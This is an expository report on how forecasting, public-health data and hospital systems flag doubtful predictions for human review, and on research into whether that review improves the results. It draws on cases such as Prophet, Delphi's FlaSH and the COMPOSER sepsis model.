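A system that chose only the most likely failures would keep confirming the first pattern it found, while one that chose only for variety would find isolated errors but rarely enough similar ones to confirm a pattern. Methods that choose cases to improve a model did not do well at this task in the experiments. Nguyen and Nguyen worked with classifiers, so a forecasting company would first have to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

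Cases chosen this way are good for finding faults, but they overstate how common faults are because the selection deliberately favours failures. To estimate how common faults are, the company also needs a random sample of unflagged cases. If it checks 300 and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged cases are bad. With 970 unflagged forecasts, that still allows for up to nine misses a day.

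## How do forecasting organisations send exceptions to human reviewers?

Managers had more forecasts than they could check long before machine learning. A warehouse with 10,000 products needs a sales forecast for each one every month, so its planners check only the exceptions. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, observed that writers on this practice had rarely explained what an exception is. He defined one as a significant change with an identifiable cause, which includes the hill town's stuck thermometer but not one more unpredictable order at the steelworks. Software can test whether a change is significant, but finding the cause usually takes a person.

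Organisations differ in what triggers a review, what the reviewer gets to see and what happens to the forecast in the meantime.

### Watching the errors in stock control

In 1964 D. W. Trigg proposed a signal that planners can calculate for each product from its recent forecast errors. Let eₜ be actual sales minus forecast sales in period t. The planner keeps two running averages, one of the errors with their signs and one of their sizes:

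Eₜ = α·eₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁

Mₜ = α·|eₜ| + (1 − α)·Mₜ₋₁

The tracking signal is Eₜ / Mₜ, which lies between −1 and 1. If the errors are random, positive and negative ones mostly cancel out in E, and the signal stays near 0. If the forecast is repeatedly too low, E approaches M and the signal approaches 1. The smoothing weight α sets how much the newest error counts. Baylor University's course notes *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* give a limit of 0.5 when α is 0.1 and 0.74 when α is 0.2.

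Suppose a product's monthly forecast has typically been off by 10 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Then a competitor closes, and sales exceed the forecast by 15 units every month. With a weight of 0.2, the signal changes as follows.

| Month | Error | Smoothed error | Smoothed absolute error | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | +15 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 0.27 |
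| 2 | +15 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 0.46 |
| 3 | +15 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 0.59 |
| 4 | +15 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 0.68 |
| 5 | +15 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 0.75 |

The signal passes 0.74 only in the fifth month, and by the time the planner gets the flag, customers have asked for 75 units that nobody forecast. A novelty score might never have raised a flag, because this is concept shift, and the price, the season and the previous month's sales all looked ordinary when the competitor closed.

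Using the smaller weight of 0.1, with its own limit of 0.5, does not give an earlier warning, since that signal also crosses its limit in the fifth month. Larger errors trigger a warning somewhat sooner. With errors of +30 a month, three times the usual size, the signal just passes 0.74 in the third month.

The table assumes that the forecaster doesn't adjust for its errors. If it corrects itself by a fifth of each error, the errors shrink from 15 units to about 3 by the eighth month, when the signal first reaches 0.75 and the planner would investigate a problem that had almost gone away.

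A tracking signal is also a poor way to catch a single bad forecast. Starting from the same position, one error would have to exceed about 114 units, more than 11 times the usual size, to pass the limit in one step. The hill town's record cold morning, with a forecast 6% too low, would not be flagged. The signal also does not respond when a forecaster becomes less accurate in both directions. With errors that alternate between +15 and −15, it never rises above 0.27, so a planner should watch the smoothed absolute error as well.

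*Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found that the limits then available could produce false-alarm rates substantially different from the advertised ones. For a warehouse that checks 10,000 products each month, a real rate of 3% instead of an advertised 1% would mean 300 false alarms a month instead of 100. The paper also found that better smoothing weights substantially improved two common signals, and that the smoothed version did better than one based on a running total of errors. Instead of depending on published limits, a company can run the signal on its own forecast errors from stable periods and count how often it would have raised a flag.

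### Prophet: flags on models that need repair

A tracking signal tells the planner that something is wrong with a product's forecast, but not what. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, describe a system at Facebook whose flags come with a likely diagnosis. Their forecasting software, Prophet, treats a series as a sum of parts:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + error.

Here g is the trend, s the weekly and yearly cycles, and h the effect of holidays and other listed events. The model's only inputs are the date and that list of events. A novelty score would be useless for such a model, because every future date lies outside the range of the training data.

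The flags instead come from a rolling-origin test, in which the software goes back to several past cut-off dates and forecasts the next H days from each, using only the data available by then. Taylor and Letham generally space the cut-offs H/2 days apart, or about one per quarter for a 180-day forecast. Daily cut-offs would take more computing and add little information, because forecasts made a day apart have nearly identical errors. The software also tests simple baselines this way, such as repeating the last value or using the average of all past values. Three patterns in the results point to a problem.

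| Pattern in the replayed forecasts | Likely cause | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors compared with the baselines | The model has the wrong form for this series | Adjust the trend or the seasonal cycles |
| Large errors from every method on the same date | The data contain an outlier | Remove it |
| A sharp rise in error from one cut-off to the next | The process behind the data has changed | Add a date at which the trend may change, or model the two periods separately |

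Analysts receive the flags in order of priority and see the forecast plotted against the history, with the trend and the cycles shown separately. They correct the forecast by changing the model's settings instead of overwriting its numbers, so the correction carries over to later forecasts. They need no statistical training to do this. For example, someone who knows when a product launched can enter the date, and someone who knows the size of a market can enter a limit on growth.

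The replay is slow to reveal a change, though. With a 180-day horizon, the software can fully score only forecasts whose cut-offs are at least 180 days old. The paper's main example is the number of events that Facebook users created. One replayed forecast of that number missed a change in trend, which the model picked up only after three more months of data.

Taylor and Letham say they have only anecdotal evidence that analysts improve accuracy. They compared Prophet with four other automatic methods on the Facebook series, and Prophet had clearly smaller errors. But Prophet ran on its default settings, so the comparison did not test the analysts' contribution.

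### Google: gaps that someone has to explain

Thomas Olavson, who leads a forecasting team at Google, argues in *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* that forecasts updated at least daily leave no time for human review. That is too sweeping for electricity, since MISO's control-room staff adjust day-ahead forecasts by hand, but it fairly describes any system in which people would have to read everything. Olavson does want people closely involved in slow decisions with high stakes, such as how much data-centre space to build years ahead.

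To forecast its own demand for servers, Google first relied on estimates from internal customers such as Search and YouTube. During annual planning, the competing forecasts often differed by a factor of two. Google then removed people from the process and spent several quarters building statistical forecasts. It never used them because their ranges were so wide that meeting its delivery targets would have required three times as much spare stock.

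Olavson now recommends comparing a proposed forecast, often from the customers, with one or more statistical benchmarks and flagging significant gaps at each update. Customers, finance staff and operations teams then have to agree on an explanation before they approve a consensus forecast, which can take several forecasting cycles. Sometimes they find that the gap is legitimate because the customer knows about a future product. In other cases the data scientist improves the statistical forecast by removing a past outlier, or the two forecasts gradually converge.

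At Google, disagreement between methods again triggers the review, but reviewers must also explain the disagreement, which makes it harder to approve a flagged forecast without scrutiny. A forecast of tomorrow's 24 hourly values does not justify a meeting, but a company could still ask its reviewers to record a reason for the disagreement, and later check which kinds of explanation had been right.

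### Delphi: a ranked list in place of alerts

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University publishes health data, including daily counts of cases, deaths and hospital visits, for forecasters and public authorities across the United States. Errors in such data pass directly into forecasts. *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from Nevada, where reported COVID cases jumped in March and July 2022 while actual cases were falling. Forecasts from 30 groups that reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then jumped too.

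Their system, FlaSH, looks for such values among thousands of data streams. It first corrects each stream for weekly patterns, since laboratories report fewer cases at weekends, and replaces obvious outliers so that they don't distort the model. A simple model then predicts today's value from the previous seven days. FlaSH calculates how surprising the reported value would be if everyone in the region had the same independent chance of becoming a case. In a county of 100,000 people with a prediction of 100 cases, a report of 150 would be about five standard deviations too high.

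Real predictions miss by more than that assumption allows, so FlaSH compares the result with those from past days in all counties of the same state. This gives a p-value p, and the final score is

|2p − 1|.

A value in the middle of the past results (p = 0.5) scores 0, while a very high or very low value (p = 0.999 or 0.001) scores 0.998, so sudden drops rank as high as sudden jumps.

Delphi's procedure is a form of error monitoring, because it compares a prediction with a value that has already arrived. It can also serve as an input check for someone who uses the data to forecast next week's admissions, before that forecast goes out.

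Delphi ranks values and lets the reviewer decide how far down the list to go. One reason is that no single alert threshold would have suited all 13 of its experts who marked the points worth investigating in five streams. The average number they chose ranged from fewer than two to more than six. FlaSH was also good at finding points that people overlook. It gave an average rank of 1.3 to points that most experts thought worth investigating but many said they would probably have missed, compared with 8 for a basic version of the same kind of model. However, the experts judged only points that at least one of the tested algorithms had ranked highly, so the study could not count irregularities that every algorithm missed.

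The volume of data strengthens the case for ranking. *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data* (Joshi, 2025) reports that Delphi's reviewers find about 200 significant events a week among 15 million new values, or one in 75,000. Flagging 0.1% of values would produce 15,000 alerts a week, and at most 1.3% of them would identify significant events.

A ranking is useful only if it puts the values in a definite order. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (2024) describes a successor to FlaSH that experts have used since April 2023, on about 3.5 million values a day. An alternative method left about 14,000 values tied, so reviewers could do little except pick at random, while the new method left about 21 tied. According to *Outlier Ranking for Large-Scale Public Health Data* (Joshi et al., 2024), experts using the new method reported finding outliers worth investigating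 9.1 times as fast as before. Previously, volunteers had met once a week and looked through the data without any detector, so much of the gain may come from having a list at all.

A later paper, *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), reports that reviewers in a three-month evaluation were 54 times as efficient with the ranking system as with traditional alerts, and used it more. These results describe the reviewers' work and don't show how much anyone's forecasts improved.

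*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) lists three tasks for reviewers: finding unusual values, putting them in context, and deciding whether to continue down the ranked list. Reviewers compare a county with its neighbours, its state and the nation, which can help them tell a reporting error from an outbreak. They often decide whether to continue by how serious the last few points were. This resembles the cost rule for setting a threshold, but it works only if the ranking is good. Otherwise, reviewers may stop after a run of trivial cases and miss a serious one further down.

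### COMPOSER: a sepsis model that can decline to predict

In a hospital, a detector can also withhold a prediction. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a neural network that makes hourly estimates of whether a patient will develop sepsis. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and the time since each measurement.

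Before predicting, COMPOSER compares the patient's features with two stored sets of examples, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. For each set it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as atypical as the new case, which is a form of conformal p-value. It makes a prediction if

p(sepsis) > 0.05 or p(no sepsis) > 0.05.

If the case fits neither set, COMPOSER marks it "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. This can happen because of a data-entry error, many missing measurements or an unfamiliar kind of patient.

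If the stored sets were a random sample of ordinary cases, the rule would reject about 5% of similar new cases or fewer. It actually rejected 14 to 25% of hourly cases, depending on the hospital and unit. The researchers had chosen the stored examples by how complete their data were and how well the model handled them, so ordinary patients with incomplete records could fail the test, and the 0.05 in the rule is not a false-alarm rate.

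Most of the cases COMPOSER rejected came from patients without sepsis. Across more than six million hourly cases, it made no prediction for about 20% of those without sepsis and 8% of those with it. In the typical patient group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour rejected, and the rest received at least one prediction.

At a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false sepsis alerts per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. The two models also handled old measurements differently, so rejecting unusual inputs does not explain the whole drop. The size of the drop is doubtful because the paper reports that almost the same share of alerts was correct for both models (24.3% and 23.0%), which is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold difference in false alerts.

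The "indeterminate" label is close to the opposite of the electricity company's flag, because it withholds the model's prediction without asking anyone to look at the patient. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data could lead to a recommendation for more laboratory tests. They also suggest treating a rise in the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases as a reason to adjust the model.

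Sending every indeterminate case to a nurse would not work, because hourly predictions in a 20-bed intensive care unit add up to 480 a day, and a rejection rate of about 25% would give staff 120 requests for review. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system that adds a language model to COMPOSER. The later system still rejects unfamiliar cases, but it first sends a separate group, patients whose risk scores fall in an uncertain range, to the language model, which assesses 19 possible conditions.

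### What happened when hospitals used COMPOSER

Two emergency departments in San Diego switched on COMPOSER in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,152 sepsis patients from the next five months with 5,065 from the two years before.

When a patient's risk score passed a threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's record saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Each nurse received only 1.65 alerts per month on average. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and left about 6% of alerts unanswered.

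After COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for season, patient numbers and how ill the patients were estimated that 11.4% would have died without it (95% range 9.8 to 13.0%), a difference of 22 deaths. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on whether mortality would have risen without COMPOSER, as the model predicted.

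The study cannot show that COMPOSER caused the improvement. Boussina and colleagues did not assign patients or departments at random, and both departments started using the system at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Staff attended training sessions before the launch and received frequent feedback afterwards, and the researchers suggest that everyone may have become more alert to sepsis during this period. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor, but nurses may have done so for patients who were more obviously ill.

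Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study would not show that marking unfamiliar cases helped, because indeterminate cases produced no alert and nurses responded only to high risk scores. To measure the effect of rejection, a hospital would have to compare COMPOSER with a version that gives every patient a score. Rejection may have helped indirectly by keeping alerts rare enough for nurses to take them seriously, but nobody has tested this.

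Other sepsis alerts seem to have a similar effect to COMPOSER. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites an analysis of 22 studies in which emergency-department alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. The estimated reduction with COMPOSER was 17%. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and patients differed, but it gives no sign that a system that can decline to predict saves more lives than one that can't.

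### The National Hurricane Center: people judge every forecast

Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center decide which models best capture a particular storm and blend them, without waiting for a flag. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, explains that individual models' predictions can change drastically from one run to the next. The centre began using AI models in June 2025 and in 2026 added one from Google DeepMind to some of the blends that guide its forecasts of storm tracks and intensity.

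The specialists also have information that the models' output does not include. Brown mentions live data from aircraft and satellites, which the specialists use to work out a storm's current structure. This could help them spot a failure like the one in the FourCastNet experiment. If aircraft data showed that a storm was strengthening faster than predicted, they would have a reason to distrust the forecast, even if all copies of the model agreed.

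Reviewing every forecast is affordable because there are few storms at a time and mistakes are so expensive. Suppose a bad hurricane forecast costs $100 million, a specialist's review costs $10,000, and reviews repair one bad forecast in ten. By the cost rule, the centre should review any forecast with more than a 0.1% chance of being bad, compared with 8% for the electricity company. In practice, every hurricane forecast exceeds the 0.1% threshold.

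Brown's account describes how the specialists work but does not measure how much they improve on the best blend of models. The electricity company can still borrow the idea that a sharp change in a forecast from one run to the next is a warning sign, available before the true value is known. If the company forecasts Thursday's demand on both Tuesday and Wednesday, it can send a reviewer the forecasts for districts with unusually large revisions.

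### What happens while a case waits

Some of these organisations let people use a forecast until someone objects, while others wait for approval.

| Arrangement | What triggers review | What the reviewer sees | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking signal | A run of errors in one direction | The signal and the recent errors | The warehouse keeps using the forecast |
| Prophet | Errors in replayed forecasts | Plots of past forecasts and their parts | The automatic forecast is still available |
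| Google's capacity planning | A gap between forecasts | Competing forecasts and the reasons for them | There is no consensus forecast until the approvers agree |
| Delphi | A high place in the daily ranking | The calculations and related data streams | Data users may already have the value |
| COMPOSER | A high risk score | An alert with the main reasons | Usual care continues, without a score if the case is indeterminate |
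| National Hurricane Center | Every storm | Several models, aircraft and satellite data | The specialist decides before the forecast goes out |

Waiting for approval suits Google's decisions about data centres because construction takes years. A grid operator with a fixed publication deadline has to publish something, so it needs a rule for flagged forecasts that nobody has reviewed by then.

Suppose ten of the electricity company's 30 flagged forecasts are still waiting for review at the deadline. If 20% of such forecasts are bad, and 30% of forecasts from a simple rule are bad in the same conditions, the company should release the ten and tell the buyers that nobody has checked them. If a thermometer is stuck, a fallback that doesn't use it would be the better choice. The company can compare the options using past cases and set a default for each kind of flag in advance.

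Releasing the forecast by default can also create extra work for downstream users. If a health forecaster downloads a faulty case count in the morning and Delphi's reviewers find the fault in the afternoon, the forecaster has to learn of the fault and then run the forecast again.

### What EU law will require

Human oversight will become a legal duty for some forecasters. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

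Article 14 does not require a person to check every forecast, and it does not prescribe a detector or threshold. A system of flags could help meet the duty if reviewers have the time and authority to reject flagged forecasts. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label would help less by itself, because it does not specify what staff should do next.

Whether the article applies depends on how an organisation uses its forecaster. The act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in electricity supply, so a forecast used only to buy electricity may fall outside the list.

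The duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but an amending regulation, 2026/1744, postponed this to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Other high-risk systems, mainly those built into regulated products such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The postponement did not change the oversight duties for Annex III uses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the reform for this reason, arguing that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the reform delayed them without fixing them.

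## Does human review make flagged forecasts better?

A review can also make a forecast worse. Suppose the electricity company's detector flags 58 forecasts in a day, of which only 8 are bad. If reviewers repair half of the bad forecasts and spoil a tenth of the good ones, they fix 4 and damage 5, so the company releases 9 bad forecasts from this batch instead of 8.

With the earlier costs of €500 per bad forecast and €20 per review, the repairs save €2,000, the damage costs €2,500 and the reviews cost €1,160. The company loses €1,660 that day. Let p be the chance that a flagged forecast is bad, r the share of bad forecasts that reviewers repair, and s the share of good forecasts that they spoil. Review reduces the number of bad forecasts only if

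p · r > (1 − p) · s.

In this example the left side is 6.9% and the right side is 8.6%. Review would reduce the number of bad forecasts only if reviewers spoiled fewer than 8% of the good ones, and it would cover the cost of their time only if they spoiled fewer than about 3.4%. The same reviewers would be worth paying if more than 23% of the flagged forecasts were bad.

Counting bad forecasts ignores the size of the errors. Suppose reviewers repair four forecasts, cutting each error from 10% to 4%, and spoil five others, raising each error from 4% to 6%. The repairs remove 24 percentage points of error in total and the damage adds 10, so the average error falls even though more forecasts are over the 5% limit. This is an improvement if the company's costs rise steadily with the error, but it may not be if they jump at the limit.

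The company can measure the effect of its own reviews without an experiment, because demand doesn't depend on the forecast. Once the meter readings arrive, it can calculate for each reviewed case

benefit = |y − ŷ| − |y − h|,

where y is actual demand, ŷ the model's forecast and h the reviewer's. For the hill town this is 4 − 1, or 3 MW. A hospital can't do the same so easily, because the treatment that follows a warning changes what happens to the patient. Most of the published evidence comes from situations that only resemble the review of flagged forecasts.

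### Call workers who saw wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault produced wrong scores for some cases. Staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most cases a score from 1 to 20, reflecting the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Cases with a removal score of 18 or higher were labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

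The fault fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real counts. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases labeled "mandatory" and overrode the label in the other 34%. When the label was wrong, they overrode it in 43% of cases.

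Staff dealt better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had the "mandatory" label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations suggest these were good decisions. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

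Staff had information that the model lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct values in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped. A reviewer who can compare a stuck thermometer with a second one nearby is in a similar position.

A label counts as wrong in this study if it differed from the one the model would have given with correct inputs. Most of the scoring errors were small, and a case just below the cut-off may still deserve an investigation, so the 57% does not mean that wrong labels misled staff in 57% of cases. The study looks back at decisions already made, so it can't show which information influenced staff's decisions. Nobody had flagged the faulty scores, so the study shows that people can notice errors unprompted, but not how they respond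 to a flag.

### Experiments with unfamiliar inputs

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people do better than a model on cases unlike its training data. They used three prediction tasks: whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which profession a person had, based on a short biography. They trained the first two models only on defendants above about 25 and the third only on longer biographies, then used younger defendants and very short biographies as the unfamiliar cases.

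Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows the accuracy of the model and of the participants who worked without its help.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
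| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but people with help still did not significantly beat the model in any task. Participants followed the model's mistakes less often on unfamiliar cases in the two tasks about defendants, but not in the profession task.

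The gap narrowed in the first two tasks mainly because the model got worse. People working alone also got worse, by about five percentage points, even though they had no training data for the new cases to differ from. Younger defendants may be harder to predict. If so, a detector would correctly flag cases where the model is likely to err, but reviewers could do little to improve the forecasts. Professional reviewers might do better than these participants, who had no expertise.

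Liu and colleagues did not flag the unfamiliar cases. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested an explicit warning in *Warnings and Endorsements*. They suspected that people adjust a model's predictions by similar amounts whether or not the input is unusual. Suppose the best correction is to add 1 MW on ordinary days and 5 MW on record cold mornings. A reviewer who always adds 3 MW will be 2 MW too high on the ordinary days and 2 MW too low on the cold mornings.

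In the first online experiment, people who saw a mixture of usual and unusual inputs made predictions 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the best possible prediction as people who saw only one kind. In the second, a warning on unusual inputs reduced this distance by 35% on average. An endorsement, which marked inputs as usual, reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the warnings and endorsements also worked for inputs only slightly outside the training range, such as a morning of −16°C when the previous record low was −15°C.

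This is the most direct evidence that a flag can improve people's adjustments. But the warning helps by encouraging people to make larger changes in unusual cases, which does harm when the model handles the unusual case well. For example, a large change to GraphCast's five-day forecast of the Dubai rain would probably have made it worse. The company should therefore test its warnings on its own mix of good and bad flagged forecasts.

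Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system was not confident. Four kinds of information about the system each increased people's trust in it.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK a model's assessments of 15 skin lesions, together with a score for how familiar each image was to the model. Some participants had first seen that slightly blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the model's assessment. Only this demonstration reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual assessments matched the model's performance, and going through the 15 cases did not improve the match. Everyone saw the familiarity score, so the study can't show whether the score helped.

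The form of the signal may also matter. In a randomised experiment by Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions with a simplified signal from a model than with its full risk score or with no model. The hill town's reviewer may likewise do better with the message "colder than any morning in the training data" than with a score of 0.93.

### Which adjustments help business forecasts

Companies have adjusted statistical sales forecasts by hand for decades. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the people making them were too optimistic.

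Some of this follows from arithmetic. If the model's error is e = y − ŷ and the reviewer adds a to the forecast, the new error is e − a. The adjustment helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. The hill town's forecast was 4 MW too low, so any increase of less than 8 MW would have improved it. Raising it by 0.5 MW would have improved it by only 0.5 MW, which is hardly worth a reviewer's time. People also probably make large changes when they know something specific, such as a lost contract, and small ones when they just think a number looks wrong. A company could test a rule that reviewers change a forecast only if they can give a reason and the change is at least, say, 3%.

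More recent research is also mixed. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people can be very good at spotting departures from past patterns when they have information that the model lacks. But people also see patterns in random data, underestimate uncertainty, and stay too close to the number they start from. That last habit would lead reviewers to correct a badly wrong forecast by too little.

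One possible reason for the optimism comes from a study that Fildes and colleagues summarise, in which forecasters overestimated sales because they did not distinguish between a forecast of what customers would buy and a plan for how much to stock. The same mistake can happen with electricity. If running short of power costs more than buying too much, a reviewer may add a safety margin to the forecast, and the people who buy the power may then add another. The reviewer should enter the expected demand and the margin as separate numbers.

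Regular mistakes of this kind are easy to correct. If past upward adjustments were on average twice as large as needed, the software can halve new ones. Another study in the same collection used data from a range of companies to develop a correction for biased adjustments. It found clear limits to what adjustment achieves, but also potential to remove systematic errors.

People may also treat a machine-learning model differently from an older statistical one. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers made larger adjustments after poor performance when they believed the forecasts came from AI, even though both kinds of forecast performed identically. If a company replaces its old model with a machine-learning one, reviews may therefore do more damage after a week of poor forecasts, even if the new model is no worse.

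These results may not hold at other companies. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) compared automatic, adjustable and jointly produced forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. They argue that accuracy depends on how uncertain demand is and how far ahead the forecast is made. A planner forecasting a product launch months ahead has time to ask about the launch, while the hill town's reviewer has only a few minutes.

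### Testing whether reviewers know more than the model

Comparing accuracy alone can't show whether reviewers have useful information. Someone may know about a factory closure that the model has missed and still forecast badly, because they overreact to the news. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that separates the two questions. With x as the model's inputs, y as the outcome and h as the expert's forecast, the assumption under test is that

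y is independent of h, given x.

In words, once someone knows the inputs, the expert's forecast contains no further information about the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of past cases with the same inputs, or nearly the same.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts, leaving the outcomes where they are.
3. Calculate the expert's total error in the swapped data.
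4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and count how often the swapped data have an error as low as the original.

If the reviewer uses only the model's inputs, swapping their forecasts between cases with the same inputs makes no difference to the error on average. If swapping nearly always increases the error, the reviewer was using information that isn't in the inputs. For example, suppose two winter mornings have the same inputs, and the reviewer forecasts peaks of 66 and 61 MW. The actual peaks are 67 and 60 MW. The squared errors add up to 2, but they would add up to 72 if the forecasts were swapped. The test uses hundreds of pairs because the result for one pair could be luck.

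Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and the researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, return within 30 days of discharge, or die. They compared these predictions with a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse.

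| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients who needed admission that the rule admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than either rule, largely because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission. Yet they had information that the score lacked. Among 500 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair increased the number of mistakes in 21, reduced it in 2 and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors had known nothing extra, a result this favourable to them would occur about once in 30,000 times. They may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which worsen bleeding and are not part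 of the score.

When an electricity model has hundreds of inputs, few days match on all of them. The company can instead match days by the model's forecast to test whether reviewers add information to it. Even if they do, the company should not necessarily accept their adjustments unchanged. It could fit a formula that combines the model's forecast with the reviewer's, or turn what reviewers know into a new input, such as a list of factory closures. The result would apply only to the kinds of day tested, so reviewers who add information on ordinary mornings may add none on a record cold one.

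### Written explanations

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested plain-language explanations of weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity use. A company might expect such explanations to help reviewers. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations, then stood in for human readers and judged whether each forecast was reliable.

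The researchers made altered copies of 60 weeks of data, in which past consumption was far too low for winter or far too high for summer. The language models recognised 30% of the forecasts from altered data as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations described the false inputs as if they made sense.

The explanations also made the judges more lenient. On unaltered data, the share of forecasts they wrongly called unreliable fell from 5% to under 2%. The drop from 30% to 15% may therefore have occurred because the judges were more willing to say "reliable", rather than less able to tell good data from bad. In another of the experiments, explanations written for a different week raised the judges' confidence about as much as explanations for the correct week did, and neither kind improved their accuracy.

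Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that these results are a reason to run the test with people but don't show how people would behave. They suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, so that fluent wording can't obscure the problem.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), human participants judged a language model's answers to problems. Participants who knew how to solve a problem judged best when they saw the answer without an explanation, since they could check it themselves. An explanation greatly helped those who had no idea how to solve it. Explanations may therefore help new reviewers more than experienced ones.

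### How review fails, and what can help

**Reviewers may defer to the model**, a tendency researchers call automation bias. They may act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system did not report it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that complex tasks and time pressure make this bias worse, and reviewers face both when they check flagged forecasts an hour before the deadline.

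However, they point out that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where people could in principle find the right answer. Studies of forecasting have more often found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found signs of both. People gave the model's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of their own information, but they also made less effort when the model seemed confident. A company therefore needs to measure which way its reviewers err before it tries to change their behaviour.

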